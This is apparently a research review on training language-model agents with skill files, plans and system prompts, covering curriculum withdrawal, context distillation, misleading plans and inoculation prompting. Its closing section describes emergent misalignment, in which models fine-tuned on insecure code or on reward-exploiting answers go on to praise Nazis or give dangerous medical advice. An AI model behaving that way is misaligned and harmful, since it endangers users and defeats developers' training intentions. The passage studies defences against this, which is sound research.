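Withdrawing files more gradually can make the results worse. Lu and colleagues argue from theory that removing fewer files at a time keeps training stable, but their five-stage schedule scored 71.1%, against 87.9% for the three-stage one. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, found the same with worked examples of web searches. An agent trained with three examples in its prompts, then two, then none answered 75.4% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. When they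 added a stage with one example, it answered only 20.8% correctly.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the extra stage taught the agent to stop searching too soon. But the untrained model scored 40.8% without searching, so the longer schedule left the agent worse than it was before training. That looks more like a failed training run than the ordinary effect of one more stage. Neither result proves that withdrawing the files quickly is better, but there is no good evidence for adding stages either.

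Adaptive schedules withdraw a skill when tests show that the agent no longer needs it, but these tests are noisy. When Zhong and colleagues estimated a skill's benefit twice, the two estimates had opposite signs 23% of the time with one attempt per estimate and 16% of the time with eight. To guard against this noise, *R²Orch* (2026) requires a minimum number of tests and withdraws a skill only when the expected loss is small. SKILLC's smoothing serves the same purpose.

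### What to withdraw first

SKILL0 drops the files with the smallest measured benefit first. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that a skill can have zero benefit either because the agent no longer needs it or because the agent fails with or without it. They tested 844 skills on a 27-billion-parameter model. A rule like SKILL0's, which removes every skill with no positive benefit, removed 45% of the skills that the model could do without and 53% of those for tasks that the model failed either way.

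Wang and colleagues instead recommend removing a skill only when the unaided score is high. They also check that the skill helps at least one other model, because a high score may just mean that the test was too easy to require it. They are concerned with libraries that people keep using, where wrongly removing a skill does lasting harm. In training, dropping an unhelpful file does no harm at first, but a trainer who takes the lack of benefit as a sign of learning will miss that the agent still cannot do the task. It is better to rewrite the file, or keep it until the agent has learned enough to follow it.

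The order of withdrawal can also depend on what each kind of support does. Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, withdrew parts of a scaffold from an agent that answers questions about code. They first removed the checks on its answers, then the prescribed workflow, and finally the record of what it had already done. Each stage used example runs with less support, mixed with some earlier examples. They tested every checkpoint at all four levels of support.

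When tested with only its tools, the 9-billion-parameter agent scored 5.0 points higher on one benchmark and 3.1 points higher on another after the second stage than before withdrawal began. Further withdrawal did not always help, so trainers should keep the earlier checkpoints, as the best one may come before the end of the schedule.

### Signs of withdrawing too early or too late

A skill file was probably withdrawn too early if the model's unaided success rate on that type of task stops rising, or falls, soon afterwards. Another sign is an increase in groups where every attempt fails. Restoring the file for those tasks is a reasonable response, but SKILLC never restores a skill.

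Withdrawal has probably come too late if success with the skill file keeps rising while success without it stays flat. A small gap between the two scores is not a reason to withdraw the file if the gap is small because both scores are low. The agent trained on the five-stage schedule had a gap of less than one point but scored almost 8 points below the agent that had never seen a skill file.

An agent can also lose a skill after learning to work without the file. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), agents learned one family of skills after another, and unaided success on an old family could fall to zero within a few steps of training on a new one. Continuing to train on some of the old tasks prevented most of this loss, so a trainer who withdraws a file should keep its tasks in the training mix and keep testing the agent on them without the file.

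## Distilling guided behaviour into a model that works without guidance

Withdrawing a skill file during training works only if the agent still succeeds often enough to earn rewards. Context distillation does not need rewards, because it trains a model without guidance to imitate, token by token, one that has guidance. The model can therefore learn even from wrong answers.

### How context distillation works

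The method uses two models, often copies of the same one. The teacher has the guidance in its prompt, and the student has only the task. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, train the student in three steps:

1. The student answers a task without the guidance.
2. The teacher reads the guidance, the task and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but at each position in the answer it assigns a probability to every possible next token.
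3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.

Let x be the task, r the guidance and y an answer of n tokens. If p stands for the teacher's predictions and q for the student's, the loss for one answer is

(1/n) · Σₜ KL(q(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, r, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

The student's side of this formula does not contain r, so training improves the unguided case directly instead of relying on gains to carry over from the guided case. Some loss remains if r contains facts that the student cannot recover.

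This version is on-policy, meaning that the student learns from text it generated. In the older, off-policy version, the teacher generates answers with the guidance in its context, and the student learns to predict them. The student is therefore not trained to continue from its own mistakes, which it will have to do in use. Off-policy training also usually takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, whereas the formula above penalises it for writing text that the teacher gives low probability.

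Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt tells a model to greet customers with "Good morning".

| Position | Possible tokens | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Good" or "Hi" | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| Second, after "Good" | "morning" or "day" | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 or 0.5 |

If the student writes "Good day", the divergence is 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) = 1.76 at the first position and 0.51 at the second, so the loss is their average, 1.13. Training then makes both "Good" and "morning" more likely. But the student starts with "Hi" nine times out of ten, and it learns nothing from those answers about what should follow "Good". The teacher starts with "Good" nine times out of ten, so off-policy training trains the student on both words from the beginning.

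Ye and colleagues distilled two kinds of system prompt, one for medical questions and one for classifying harmful content, into three models each. In all six cases, the distilled model scored higher without the prompt than the untrained model did with it. Before distillation, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.4% on the medical questions without the prompt and 52.6% with it. Without the prompt, it scored 62.3% after on-policy distillation and 58.5% after off-policy distillation. On-policy training did better in five of the six cases, but with 500 test questions, only the largest lead, 5.3 points, is clearly more than chance.

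Surprisingly, students beat their teachers even though the loss contains only the teachers' predictions. Part of what the students learned may have been how to format an answer. On the harmful-content task, Llama-3.2-3B initially scored 30.7% without the prompt. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so many of its answers were probably unreadable.

### Distilling a skill only where it helped

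Guidance is sometimes useless or harmful, and distillation would teach the student to imitate its effects anyway. *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing each skill first. The agent trains without skills, then summarises its own successful attempts as short written skills. It attempts later tasks both with relevant skills in its prompt and without them. The training program distils the guided attempts only if they earn a higher average reward than the unguided ones.

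The student then learns to take the same actions with no skill in its prompt. The loss leaves out the agent's written reasoning, which might refer to a skill that the student can't see. It gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage and no weight to actions with a negative advantage. The training is off-policy and uses the guided agent's actions instead of the teacher's full set of probabilities.

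Before distillation, the agent scored 80.5% on WebShop with its skills and 71.9% without them. After distillation, it scored 81.3% without them. These three scores match 103, 92 and 104 successes out of 128 tasks, so the agent completed 12 more tasks without skills after distillation than before. Reinforcement learning continued during distillation and may account for some of this gain. The same kind of agent trained with GiGPO, without any skills, scored 72.8%.

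The test for whether a skill helped is noisy too. If an agent solves a task half the time and makes four attempts with a useless skill and four without it, the skill will appear to help 36% of the time. *SIRI* also tracks each skill's average benefit over many tasks and retires those that keep doing harm, which should catch some of these errors.

### When the student never produces the guided behaviour

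In the greeting example, the student could learn to write "morning" only from answers that began with "Good". Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* that longer answers make this problem worse. They used a teacher with invented facts in its prompt, such as the name of someone's coach, to teach those facts to student models. The answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. Off-policy students learned answers of every length quickly, but on-policy students learned shorter answers before longer ones and were still behind on the 32-token answers when training ended.

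The same weakness appeared in mathematics. The researchers grouped problems by how often the student solved them in 128 attempts, then trained it on 100 problems from each group. On-policy distillation worked better than off-policy on problems the student solved more than 60% of the time, but lost this advantage on harder ones. On problems the student had never solved, off-policy distillation helped a lot and on-policy distillation barely helped. This is a serious limitation because developers mostly add guidance for tasks the model cannot yet do.

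Their remedy, localised context distillation, combines the two approaches. The model finds the part of its own attempt that went wrong and writes a hint for it. The teacher then rewrites only that part, starting from the student's text, and the student learns from the rewrite. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B, tested without guidance.

| Training | Average of eight mathematics benchmarks | WebShop | ALFWorld |
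|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 18.0% | 22.9% |
| Off-policy | 41.1 | 43.4% | 18.4% |
| On-policy | 42.4 | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| Localised | 48.0 | 52.4% | 33.1% |

Results were worse when the researchers picked the starting point of the rewrite at random or let the teacher rewrite everything after the mistake. With a second model, Falcon3-10B, the lead in mathematics was only 1.3 points. The table also has no comparison with plain GRPO, so it doesn't show whether distillation is the best use of the same computing power.

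### When the teacher knows the solution

Many researchers give the teacher a worked solution to each problem. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) show how this can backfire. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard problems. Without the solutions, it got 30% right, and its answers averaged about 13,000 tokens, including 182 words such as "wait" or "perhaps". With the solutions, it got 98% right, and its answers averaged about 1,900 tokens, including 9 such words.

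The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without access to the solutions, and another on 800 correct answers written with access to them. The original model scored 54.8 on the AIME 2024 competition, the first copy 51.0 and the second 20.2. They conclude that the second copy had learned to write confidently, as if it already knew the solution, and had stopped expressing the doubts that help a model catch its mistakes. It had also learned to write much shorter answers, and this experiment doesn't separate the effect of shorter answers from that of the confident style.

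On-policy training did not prevent the problem. When the teacher had the full solution, the same model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%. It fell less when the researchers removed most of the reasoning from the solution.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that the damage appears mainly when models can write long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did about as well as before or better, but they lost most of the benefit of longer answers. Training on short answers doesn't fully explain this, because a larger teacher that saw only the problem improved the student under the same conditions, and adding a model solution to that teacher's prompt reversed the gain.

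### Whether the solution is what helps

Even if the student improves, the solution shown to the teacher may not be the cause. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the solution with other text. In the main comparison, the teacher and student used the same thinking mode, and the teacher's extra text was either the problem's solution, an unrelated problem with its solution, or only the correct answer. The table gives the average change in score across five models, for two limits on the length of the student's answers during training.

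| Teacher's extra text | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's solution | +0.9 points | −1.0 |
| An unrelated problem and solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| The answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Using the right solution instead of an unrelated one added 1.6 points in the shorter setting and almost nothing in the longer one. Wrong answers worked about as well as right ones. In a separate test, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 34.0 to 39.9 with correct answers in the teacher's prompt, and to 42.2 and 40.8 with two kinds of wrong answer. The accuracy of two models also generally declined over 300 training steps.

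As described earlier, Qiu and Agarwal got their largest gains by pairing a teacher in thinking mode with students that had it off, and the teacher did not need the solution. Li and colleagues found much the same with this pairing: the average score was 56.2 when the teacher had the solution and 55.4 when it did not. Both experiments suggest that the gains come mostly from the teacher's thinking mode.

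If the teacher and student are the same model with the same mode and prompt, their predictions match and training changes nothing. The starting model is therefore the natural control for measuring what the solution adds. Qiu and Agarwal found that, with thinking mode on for both teacher and student, 100 updates of standard distillation from a teacher given the solution left students 1.9 to 3.6 points below the starting model. A variant called Purified OPSD left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. This variant discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model's predictions. Solutions can therefore help, but standard distillation did not reliably pass the benefit to the student.

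One reason may be that the teacher can use a solution without recognising the student's errors. When a 4-billion-parameter teacher continued from a student's mistake, it recovered 88.5% of the time with the solution and 66.0% without it. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked teachers of three sizes whether partial answers were correct so far, the teachers with the solution flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the flawed answers. A teacher that doesn't detect a mistake may do little to train the student to avoid it.

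Unrelated solutions did much better in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3-8B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024 before training, 45.0% after training with the problems' own solutions and 55.8% after training with solutions to other problems. It ran with thinking mode off, whereas three of the five models in the table above were thinking models, which tend to benefit less. The content still mattered somewhat, since physics examples lowered accuracy and made many answers repeat endlessly.

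General advice may work better in the teacher's prompt than a solution. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate English statements into formal logic. One teacher's prompt contained the correct translation of each problem, while another's contained a single instruction about a common formatting error. On datasets not used in training, the second teacher's students scored 4 to 17 points higher in seven of eight comparisons. The same instruction applies to every problem, so the student can store it in its weights.

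The best level of detail may depend on the student. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with short descriptions of a strategy, a way of framing the problem, or the problem's category. The best short description beat the full solution by 1.4 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.6 at 8 billion, but the full solution was best at 1.7 billion. These differences are small and come from comparing the best checkpoints of single runs.

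### What happens when the guidance returns

A distilled student may receive its old guidance again, for example if a customer pastes the original system prompt back in. In *When Context Returns*, Wang and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and task, covering system prompts, text games and mathematics. Restoring the guidance lowered accuracy in eight of them. Four of those drops ranged from 9.5 to 18.2 points, and the other four were 2.1 points or less and could easily be chance.

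They define context harm as the probability that the model gets a task wrong with the guidance, given that it gets it right without:

context harm = P(wrong with guidance | right without guidance)

Llama-3.2-3B's results show why harm from the prompt needs its own measure. Before training, the model scored 60.0% on medical questions without its prompt and 73.2% with it. After distillation, it scored 74.8% without the prompt but only 65.3% with it, and context harm was 15.7%. The model had become worse at using the prompt, even though its added dependence of −22.7 points would look excellent on its own.

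To constrain the student's guided output as well, the researchers add a second term to the loss:

total loss = distillation loss + β · KL(q(· | x) ‖ q(· | x, r))

The new term uses two predictions from the student, one with guidance and one without. Training holds the unguided prediction fixed and moves the guided one towards it. The term is computed at each token of answers the student has already written, so it adds one pass through the model per training step. β was 0.5 in most settings.

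Suppose the student has learned to start with "Good" 90% of the time without the greeting prompt, but does so only 60% of the time with it. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23, which adds 0.11 to the loss. By Pinsker's inequality, no outcome's probability can differ between the two cases by more than √(0.23/2), or 0.34, and the actual difference here is 0.30. So if the divergence over whole answers is small, restoring the guidance cannot change accuracy much.

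The added term reduced context harm in 12 of the 14 settings, by 7.2 points on average across all 14. It also raised the share of tasks that the model got right both with and without guidance by 5.3 points. Three of the four game settings account for about two thirds of the total reduction in context harm, and the median reduction was just under 4 points.

Some of the measured harm is probably due to chance. In the games and mathematics, the model sampled its answers, so it could succeed once and fail the next time with the same prompt. In one version of FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the distilled model won 63.8% of games without guidance and 52.6% with it. If the two results were unrelated, context harm would be 47.4%, compared with the measured 41.2%. Running the unguided test twice would show how much harm to expect by chance.

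The added term can also remove the benefit of guidance. In another version of FrozenLake, a smaller student distilled without the term won 86.5% of games with guidance and 73.4% without guidance. With the term, it won 70.1% with guidance and 74.5% without, and context harm rose from 5.6% to 13.3%. The term always pulls the guided output towards the unguided one, so it works best once the student has absorbed the guidance. Wang and colleagues also tried training the guided student to match the teacher directly, but in the one setting they tested, its guided accuracy collapsed early in training and recovered slowly.

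### System prompts for classifying harmful content

In four of the settings, the system prompt included instructions for judging whether a statement was hateful or offensive. These instructions shape the model's behaviour as well as its skill, since they cover context, intent and sarcasm. The test used 498 examples, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so sampling did not add to the measured harm.

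| Model | Before training, no prompt | Before training, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, with prompt | Context harm | Harm with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1% | 77.5% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 77.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 75.7% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3% | 79.9% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 5.5% | 3.3% |

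Restoring the prompt hardly changed accuracy, but it did change individual classifications. For Llama-3.1-8B, it turned about 28 correct classifications into errors and about 22 errors into correct ones. A developer who restores a safety prompt as a precaution could therefore see a steady overall score while the model starts to misjudge statements it classified correctly without the prompt.

The rules in the prompt do not account for all of the overturned answers. On the medical questions, the prompt for Qwen3-8B was only "You are a helpful assistant", yet restoring it after distillation overturned 3.7% of correct answers. Any change to a prompt may have an effect of roughly that size.

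The added term reduced harm for all four models and slightly improved their scores without the prompt. But Llama-3.2-3B's score with the prompt fell from 77.5% to 74.4%, because the prompt had still been helping it. All of these results come from single training runs, and they cover only whether a model recognises harmful content, not whether it refuses to produce it.

Distilling a prompt can also damage behaviour that the prompt doesn't cover. When Wang and colleagues distilled the medical prompt into Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy at classifying harmful content fell substantially as training went on, both with and without a prompt. Training with the added term preserved much more of that accuracy. A developer who distils a prompt for one subject should therefore retest the model's safety behaviour, even if the training data had nothing to do with safety.

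## Keeping the guidance in use and coping when it is wrong

Withdrawal and distillation are both meant to produce a model that can work without its guidance. In some cases, keeping the guidance in the prompt permanently makes more sense. The model then has to process it on every request, and the developer has to prepare for times when it is missing or wrong.

### When to keep it

It is reasonable to keep guidance in the prompt when it changes often. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that classify content using a policy in their prompt. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise it without retraining the model. A conventional classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule requires retraining. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples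 can still be more accurate. Its own reasoning-based safety checks have also used up to 16% of total compute in some launches.

Keeping guidance also makes sense if it contains facts that the model cannot work out from the task. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested AGENTS.md files, the notes that developers leave in a code repository for AI agents. On up to 17 tasks, the files made no measurable difference to the success of Claude Code or Codex. But one file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent could otherwise learn only by waiting. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result covers only five tasks in that repository, and Codex saved no time.

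Some rules have to stay readable to people. *The Orchestration Gap* (2026) gives the example of a clinic that asks an insurer to approve a treatment. Its proposed system records which version of the insurer's rule it applied, so staff can later reconstruct why a request failed. A model with the rule in its weights leaves no such record.

General advice on how to work is a weaker candidate for keeping in use. *DataFlow-Harness* (2026) reports that such advice helped an agent build data pipelines mainly when success depended on unstated domain knowledge, and did little when the workflow was straightforward. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), skill files cut setup failures from 5.3% to 0.2%, but failures from checking code without running it fell only from 12.5% to 11.7%.

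### What it costs

Longer inputs cost money, and so does the extra work they cause. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without context files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. Files written by a language model raised the cost per task by 20% on one benchmark and 23% on another, while success fell by 0.5 and 2 points, drops that could be due to chance. Files written by the repositories' own developers raised success by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance. The agents followed the files' instructions well, which led them to explore and test more. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent would not otherwise know, such as an unusual coding convention.

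If another model writes the plans, it has to be available whenever the agent runs. Anthropic offers an "advisor" tool that lets a cheap model consult a stronger one mid-task. According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.2% on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its adviser and 19.7% alone, so losing the adviser would cut its score by more than half. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 2.7 points from the same adviser on a coding benchmark, while its cost per task fell by 11.9%. However, Sonnet had its thinking mode on only when it worked alone, so the saving may not come from the advice.

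According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, the cheaper model receives an error message and continues without advice if the adviser is overloaded or times out. The request still succeeds, so a developer who monitors only failed requests would miss the problem. When the newest Opus model is the adviser, the developer receives the advice encrypted and cannot read it, which removes one reason for keeping guidance outside the model.

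### Errors passed on from a bad plan

A plan can also be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, measured how much misleading plans harm the performance of three frontier models on mathematics, coding, web search and office automation tasks. One language model wrote useful and misleading plans for 30 tasks of each kind, and another checked that the misleading ones were plausible and that none revealed the answer. Each model then attempted every task under five conditions. The table shows one of the 12 pairings of model and kind of task.

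| Condition | Plan in the prompt | Gemini 3.7 Flash, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | No plan | 76.7% |
| Good | Eight useful steps | 83.3% |
| Partial | The first four useful steps | 80.0% |
| Mixed | The same four steps, then four misleading ones | 43.3% |
| Bad | Eight steps that lead to an error | 33.3% |

Good plans raised the score in 8 of the 12 pairings, by up to 16.8 points. Bad plans lowered it in all 12, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. Each kind had 30 tasks, so many of the differences amount to one to four tasks. The consistent direction of the effects is therefore more convincing than most of their sizes.

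These two effects determine how reliable plans have to be. If a good plan raises the score by g points and a bad one lowers it by h, plans help on average only while the share of bad ones stays below g/(g + h). For Gemini on mathematics, this limit is 6.7/(6.7 + 43.3), or about 13%. For GLM 5.2 on office automation, where good plans raised the score by 16.8 points and bad ones lowered it by 2.3, the limit is 88%.

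The Partial and Mixed conditions show what happens when a model keeps following a plan that has become misleading. Gemini's score fell by 40 points from Good to Mixed plans, which replace four useful steps with misleading ones. Partial plans only remove the useful steps, so they separate the two effects. Removing the useful steps lowered the score by 3.3 points (from 83.3% to 80.0%), and adding the misleading ones lowered it by another 36.7. Mixed plans did worse than Partial plans in 10 of the 12 pairings.

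One task was to count the arrangements of six numbers whose order (the number of repetitions that restores the starting arrangement) divides 6. The plan began correctly but then changed "divides 6" to "equals 6". A smaller model detected the inconsistency but followed the plan anyway.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a helpful beginning creates reliance that persists after the plan goes wrong, but their scores give little support for this. The Mixed plans begin well and end with the same four steps as the Bad plans. If a good beginning increased reliance, those steps should do more harm in the Mixed plans. Instead, the Mixed plans did less harm than the Bad plans in eight pairings, the same in two and more in two. The comparison is not exact, because the first half of a Bad plan sometimes sets up the later error. Still, the results show only that models follow bad steps, and don't show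 that a good start makes them more likely to do so.

### Training a model to resist bad plans

The researchers then trained two smaller models to succeed despite a bad plan. They collected correct solutions and had another model write two plans for each problem, one correct and one misleading. They fine-tuned the smaller models to produce the correct solution when given the problem and the misleading plan. They left the correct plans out of training to test whether the models would still use good advice. After fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning to reward the models for solving problems that again came with misleading plans.

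| Model and test | Training | No plan | Good plan | Bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | None | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| | Fine-tuning | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WebShop | None | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| | Fine-tuning | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% |

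On WebShop, fine-tuning cut the harm from a bad plan from 9.8 points to 0.6, but it also cut the benefit of a good one from 10.4 points to 2.8. The model had mostly learned to rely less on plans. The training objective allows this, because a model that ignores every plan can have the same loss as one that ignores only the bad ones. The trade is still good for a developer whose plans are unreliable. With bad plans, the model scored 15.4 points higher after both stages of training than the original model did, and with good plans it scored only 0.8 points lower.

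On AIME, reinforcement learning seems to make the model use good plans again but also to make it somewhat less resistant to bad ones, though each of these changes amounts to three problems out of 30. A developer who wants a model to tell good plans from bad has no reason to leave the good ones out of training, and training with both kinds would penalise a model that ignored every plan.

### What coding agents do without a plan

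Liu and colleagues studied 21,120 runs of four models under eight plan settings. All four models did worse without SWE-agent's standard plan. The researchers didn't train any of the models, so their results show how much a plan helps a model but not how much training with a plan makes a model depend on it.

Without a plan, the agents followed workflows learned in earlier training. Devstral-small found the relevant code, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the patch. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code and patched it, with little testing. The models whose workflows already resembled the plan lost the least performance without it.

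Their runs also suggest that an incomplete plan can be worse than none because it suppresses useful steps the model would otherwise take. When the plan left out only the reproduction step, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently and solved fewer issues than with no plan. Extra steps could hurt too. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues when the plan added a first step of running the existing tests, probably because the long test output distracted it from the bug.

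Even the standard plan sometimes hindered the models. Without it, each model solved between 11 and 34 issues that it had failed to solve with it, though only 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the model had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test.

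Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Long runs fill the prompt with file contents and error messages, and the reminders brought the agents back to the repair. Reminders would presumably also reinforce the mistakes in a bad plan.

### When a plan gets in a strong model's way

Outside plans may become less useful as models improve. *GREP* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) scored how well language models arrange furniture in a room. The models worked either alone or inside one of four published pipelines, which guide and adjust the layout with handwritten rules.

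| Model | Alone | LayoutGPT | LayoutVLM | DirectLayout | SceneWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.3 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.2 | 31.0 | 54.5 | 44.1 | 40.0 |

All four pipelines lowered the score of the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 4.0 to 16.2 points. On its own, Sol placed chairs around a round table, but with LayoutGPT it put them in two straight rows. Only two of the pipelines helped the weaker GPT-4.1. LayoutVLM raised its score by 14.3 points, but LayoutGPT hurt it more than it hurt Sol. The test had ten rooms. Sol also did the scoring, so it may have favoured layouts it had planned without a pipeline. The pipelines also constrain the model in ways that a written plan does not.

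*Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) gave mathematics models valid plans taken from human solutions. The plans lowered the untuned Qwen-2.5-Math-7B's scores on four of five benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the same model did about as well with the plans as without them, or slightly better, except on the hardest benchmark, AIME 2024, where its score fell from 50.4% to 47.9%. That drop is about six of 240 attempts, too few to show that plans hurt a stronger model. On the other benchmarks, the stronger model handled plans better than the weaker one, the reverse of what *GREP* suggests.

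The kind of guidance mattered more. Given relevant facts and theorems instead of plans, the tuned models gained about 4 points on average, and more on harder problems, while the untuned model lost 5.4 points.

Other studies disagree about which models benefit from written procedures. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of agents that investigate hacked computers, procedures from a security team helped most where a model's own planning was weak. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) reports that weak models did better with one sentence than with a 5,200-character procedure, and predicts that long procedures will help only frontier models. A model that plans poorly may need a procedure but be unable to follow a long one. Developers therefore cannot infer from a model's strength whether a plan will help, and should retest the plan whenever they change models.

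### What to do when the plan is missing or doubtful

The following procedure combines findings from separate experiments, so a developer should try it out before release by withholding some plans and corrupting others.

1. Before release, run the substitution tests described earlier: score the model with its usual plan, with no plan, with a plan it writes itself and with a plan for another task.
2. At the start of each run, have the program check that a plan has arrived, that it is the current version and that the files and tools it names exist. Treat a plan that fails these checks as missing.
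3. If the plan is missing, ask the planner once more. If that fails, let the model write its own plan or work without one, whichever scored higher. A model trained to write its own plans is better prepared for this.
4. If the missing guidance holds facts or rules that the model cannot look up, stop and ask a person.
5. Give the model a way to check what the guidance tells it. Wang and colleagues tested three versions of a model with false notes in the prompt and a searchable archive of the true records. All 34 correct answers came from runs that searched the archive.
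6. If a check contradicts the plan, undo the work that relied on the faulty step, drop the remaining steps and let the model finish alone. In the tests with frontier models, stopping a good plan halfway cost nothing in 9 of 12 pairings and at most 10 points in the others. Do not delete the faulty step and keep the rest without testing the shortened plan.
7. Record which plan each run used, if any, and report the success rate of runs without a plan separately. Otherwise, a planner that fails on a few per cent of requests will barely change the overall score.

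## Using dependence on a prompt to contain an unwanted trait

Developers usually want what a model learns with guidance to carry over when the guidance is removed. But some training data, such as well-documented but insecure code, teaches a useful skill together with a bad habit, and developers want only the skill to carry over. If most examples contain both, removing the bad ones leaves little to train on. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead keeps these examples and adds an instruction to show the bad habit. The model then shows the habit much less often when it is used without that instruction.

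Tan, Woodruff and colleagues described the method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) at about the same time as a team in Anthropic's Fellows Program. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has since used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Spanish and capital letters

Tan and colleagues took short mathematics problems and rewrote every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. A developer might want a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. Filtering cannot help, because every answer has both traits. The researchers instead put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example, then tested the model on ordinary chat requests without that prompt.

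GPT-4.1 learned both traits from the unmodified data. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the model almost never answered in Spanish in the test. It still often used capitals, though less than after ordinary training. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

The researchers give exact rates for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They tested it with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and again with "Be concise." added.

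| Prompt in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals | English in capitals ("Be concise.") | Spanish without capitals ("Be concise.") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with a neutral prompt scores near zero everywhere because it usually showed both traits at once. Asking for capitals worked almost perfectly. Asking for Spanish worked less well. With the plain test prompt, 61% of the answers had either both traits or neither, and the table doesn't show which. Adding two words to the test prompt more than doubled the share of answers with only the wanted trait, so testing with a single prompt can give a poor idea of how well inoculation worked.

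### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on insecure code, some models praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant." before every training example in three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit a flawed scoring rule, and statements of unpopular taste in art and music. When the models were tested without the prompt, emergent misalignment was greatly reduced in all three cases, but the models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

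In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut the rate of emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

### Why the trait may not spread

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt already makes the model show the trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.9 with it. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a token's score is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push towards Spanish is 0.99 without the prompt and only 0.1 with it. The prompt does not make capitals more likely, so the push towards capitals stays strong.

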